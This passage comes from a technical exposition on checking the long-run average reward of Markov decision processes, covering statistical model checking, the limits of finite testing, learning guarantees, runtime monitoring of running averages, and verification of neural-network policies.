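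| Does some equilibrium of average-maximising players satisfy an LTL formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some such equilibrium satisfy a formula of the type "if these things recur, so do those"? | NP-complete |

PSPACE-complete, NP-complete and coNP-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of computer memory, but all known algorithms for them can take exponential time in the worst case. A small model with a short formula may take only seconds to check.

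### What a finite test can show

Without a model, a tester can only run the system and record its rewards. This record is always finite, so it cannot refute a claim about the run's long-run average, which does not depend on any finite number of initial steps. For example, a system that has received no reward for a million steps may receive a reward of 1 at every later step, which would make its long-run average 1.

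A good test record can also be misleading. Suppose a system earns 1 per step but has a 0.0001 chance at each step of failing, after which it earns 0 forever. It will eventually fail with probability 1, so its long-run average is 0. Yet a test of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of showing no failure, and the expected average over those steps is about 0.95.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester needs about 30,000 steps. Thirty separate tests of 1,000 steps are as good as one long test here, because the risk is the same at every step. They would miss a fault that appears only after 5,000 steps of continuous use, such as a crash when a program has slowly filled up its memory.

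### A known lower bound on probabilities

The tester could not have known that 30,000 steps were enough without knowing the failure rate. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker assumption, that we know a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is within ε of the truth.

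If an action has a possible result with probability at least p_min, the chance that n tries all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

With p_min = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, that is 46,050 tries. If the system completes them all without failing, the tester can be confident that it has no such failure, because any failure would have a probability of at least 0.0001 and would very likely have appeared.

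The conclusion is unreliable if the assumed p_min is too high. A tester who assumes a p_min of 0.001 stops after 4,603 tries. If the true failure rate is 0.0001, about 63% of such tests would show no failure, and the tester would declare the system safe. Agarwal and colleagues adopt the argument from earlier work that some information about the system is necessary, and that knowing a lower bound on its probabilities is often realistic, especially compared with knowing every possible transition.

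In a larger system, the tester must divide δ among all the transitions. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of state and action, with p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Each transition then gets 0.1 × 0.05/1,000, or 0.000005. Trying each action 238 times in each state is enough to make the chance of missing a given transition that small, because the number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

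Estimating the probabilities takes far more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, bounds the error after n tries by the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n), where δ is the transition's small share of the allowed probability of failure. The bound is 0.16 after 238 tries, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 61,000 tries per action.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce this burden by collecting data mainly where it affects the result. Their program simulates runs, builds a partial model and treats a group of states as an end component once it has tried the actions there often enough without leaving the group. It maintains a lower bound on the average by assigning a value of 0 to all the probability it hasn't determined, and an upper bound by assigning that probability the highest possible value.

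They tested the program on 15 MDPs, with a permitted error of 0.01, δ = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes. It finished on only three, none with more than 8 states. On nine of the 15, the upper and lower bounds ended within 0.1 of each other. For a protocol model with three million states, the program visited 487 of them and placed the average between 0.923 and 1. For a model of a computer virus with 809 states and a true average of 0, the upper bound was still 0.53.

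A less cautious variant assumes that the program has already seen every possible next state of each action. This lowers the confidence slightly, but all 15 tests then finished, the fastest in under a second and the slowest in about ten minutes. For the virus model, the upper bound fell to 0.008. The strict method was therefore slower and gave looser bounds mostly because it allowed for transitions that did not exist.

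The method also requires testers to identify the system's exact state, choose its actions and restart it, and many testers don't have that much access. If the internal state is hidden, two situations that look the same to a tester may carry different risks.

### A known mixing time

Some earlier methods rely on a bound on the mixing time instead. If a system's current state has almost no effect on its state 1,000 steps later, a run of a million steps contains about 1,000 nearly independent stretches. With rewards between 0 and 1, treating those stretches as fully independent would give the average to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence.

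A bound of 1,000 steps on the mixing time also rules out a rare, permanent failure. A system that fails permanently with probability 0.0001 per step is certain to fail eventually, but the chance that it is still working drops below 1/4 only after almost 14,000 steps, so its mixing time is well above 1,000. The tester can't get the bound from the test itself, because a run without failures looks the same whether the system mixes quickly or has a fault that hasn't shown up yet. The bound has to come from knowledge of how the system works, such as the fact that a technician resets it every night.

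### No guarantee within a fixed time

Without such knowledge, no learning method can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy within a fixed number of steps, whether the objective is a long-run average or a temporal-logic requirement. A single example proves both cases.

Suppose a plant has two machines, and using either one earns 1 per step. One is faulty, and each use of it has a tiny chance p of stopping the plant forever. The best policy uses only the sound machine. This policy has a long-run average of 1 and satisfies the requirement "the plant runs again and again" with probability 1.

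No fixed number of learning steps is enough for a method to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability whatever p is. Suppose the method learns for a million steps and p is one in a hundred million. At least 99% of learning runs then contain no failure. In those runs the record is the same whichever machine is faulty, so the method has no evidence of which one it is. Every policy uses at least one of the machines infinitely often, so in at least one of the two possible plants, the chosen policy has a chance of 1/2 or more of eventually stopping production, and its expected average is at most 1/2. The same argument applies to any larger number of steps, because p can be smaller still.

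This is consistent with the learning method of Le and colleagues, which sets no deadline for finding an optimal policy. A known lower bound on p, p_min, removes the difficulty. If p_min is one in a hundred million, about 460 million uses of a machine would reveal a fault with 99% probability.

A fixed discount factor makes finite guarantees possible for a different reason. A fault too rare to show up during learning has almost no effect on the discounted value, even though it eventually stops the plant. With γ = 0.99, for example, a failure rate of one in a hundred million lowers that value by only about a millionth.

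### Alarms on the running average

After testing, an operator can keep monitoring the system in use. A program can update the running average after step n without storing the history, by adding (new reward − old average)/n to the old average. The running average can never prove that the long-run average is too low, but it can show that the model used to calculate the long-run average is probably wrong.

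The operator who always repairs the pump expects an average of 2.6. Over 10,000 steps, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.022. If the model is correct, the chance of an average below 2.5 is about two in a million, so such a result would be strong evidence that the pump wears out more often than one time in four. A wear probability of 27% would be enough to explain it.

An average over the whole history reacts slowly to change. If the pump breaks for good after a million steps and earns nothing from then on, the average takes 40,000 more steps to fall to 2.5. An average over the last 10,000 steps falls that far after about 385 steps. But with a fixed window and a fixed threshold, chance alone will eventually set off the alarm on an endless run, so a single alarm is only a reason to inspect the pump.

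A program can detect with certainty when some related requirements are broken. If the system must never exhaust a credit, or must recover from every loss within a set number of steps, any violation happens at a definite moment. A designer who wants to enforce a requirement during use can therefore add one of these to the long-run average.

### Policies stored in neural networks

Once training has ended, a neural network without memory is a fixed rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. If the system has a finite model, a tester can run the network once for each state and record its output, without understanding how the network works. The network and the model together then form a Markov chain, and the tools described above can calculate its long-run average exactly.

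The obstacle to checking a long-run average by model is the number of states. If 20 numbers describe the position of a robot and the tester rounds each to one of ten levels, there are 10²⁰ states. The largest model that Ashok and colleagues solved by component had 668,836. Rounding also changes the model, so an answer for the rounded version may not hold for the robot. A language model that reads its own earlier output is even harder to check, since each possible text is a different state.

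Agarwal and colleagues' testing method has a similar problem. It counts how often each action leads from one recognised state to another, but a robot with continuous positions almost never returns to exactly the same state.

Kazemi and colleagues (2026) could verify their learned policies with a model checker because they used tables and small models. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) and Frick (2026) trained neural networks and measured their performance in finite simulations. Those measurements are good evidence of how the networks behaved during the simulations. But they would almost certainly have been the same if one network had a fatal fault that occurs once in a trillion steps, even though such a fault would reduce its long-run average to 0.
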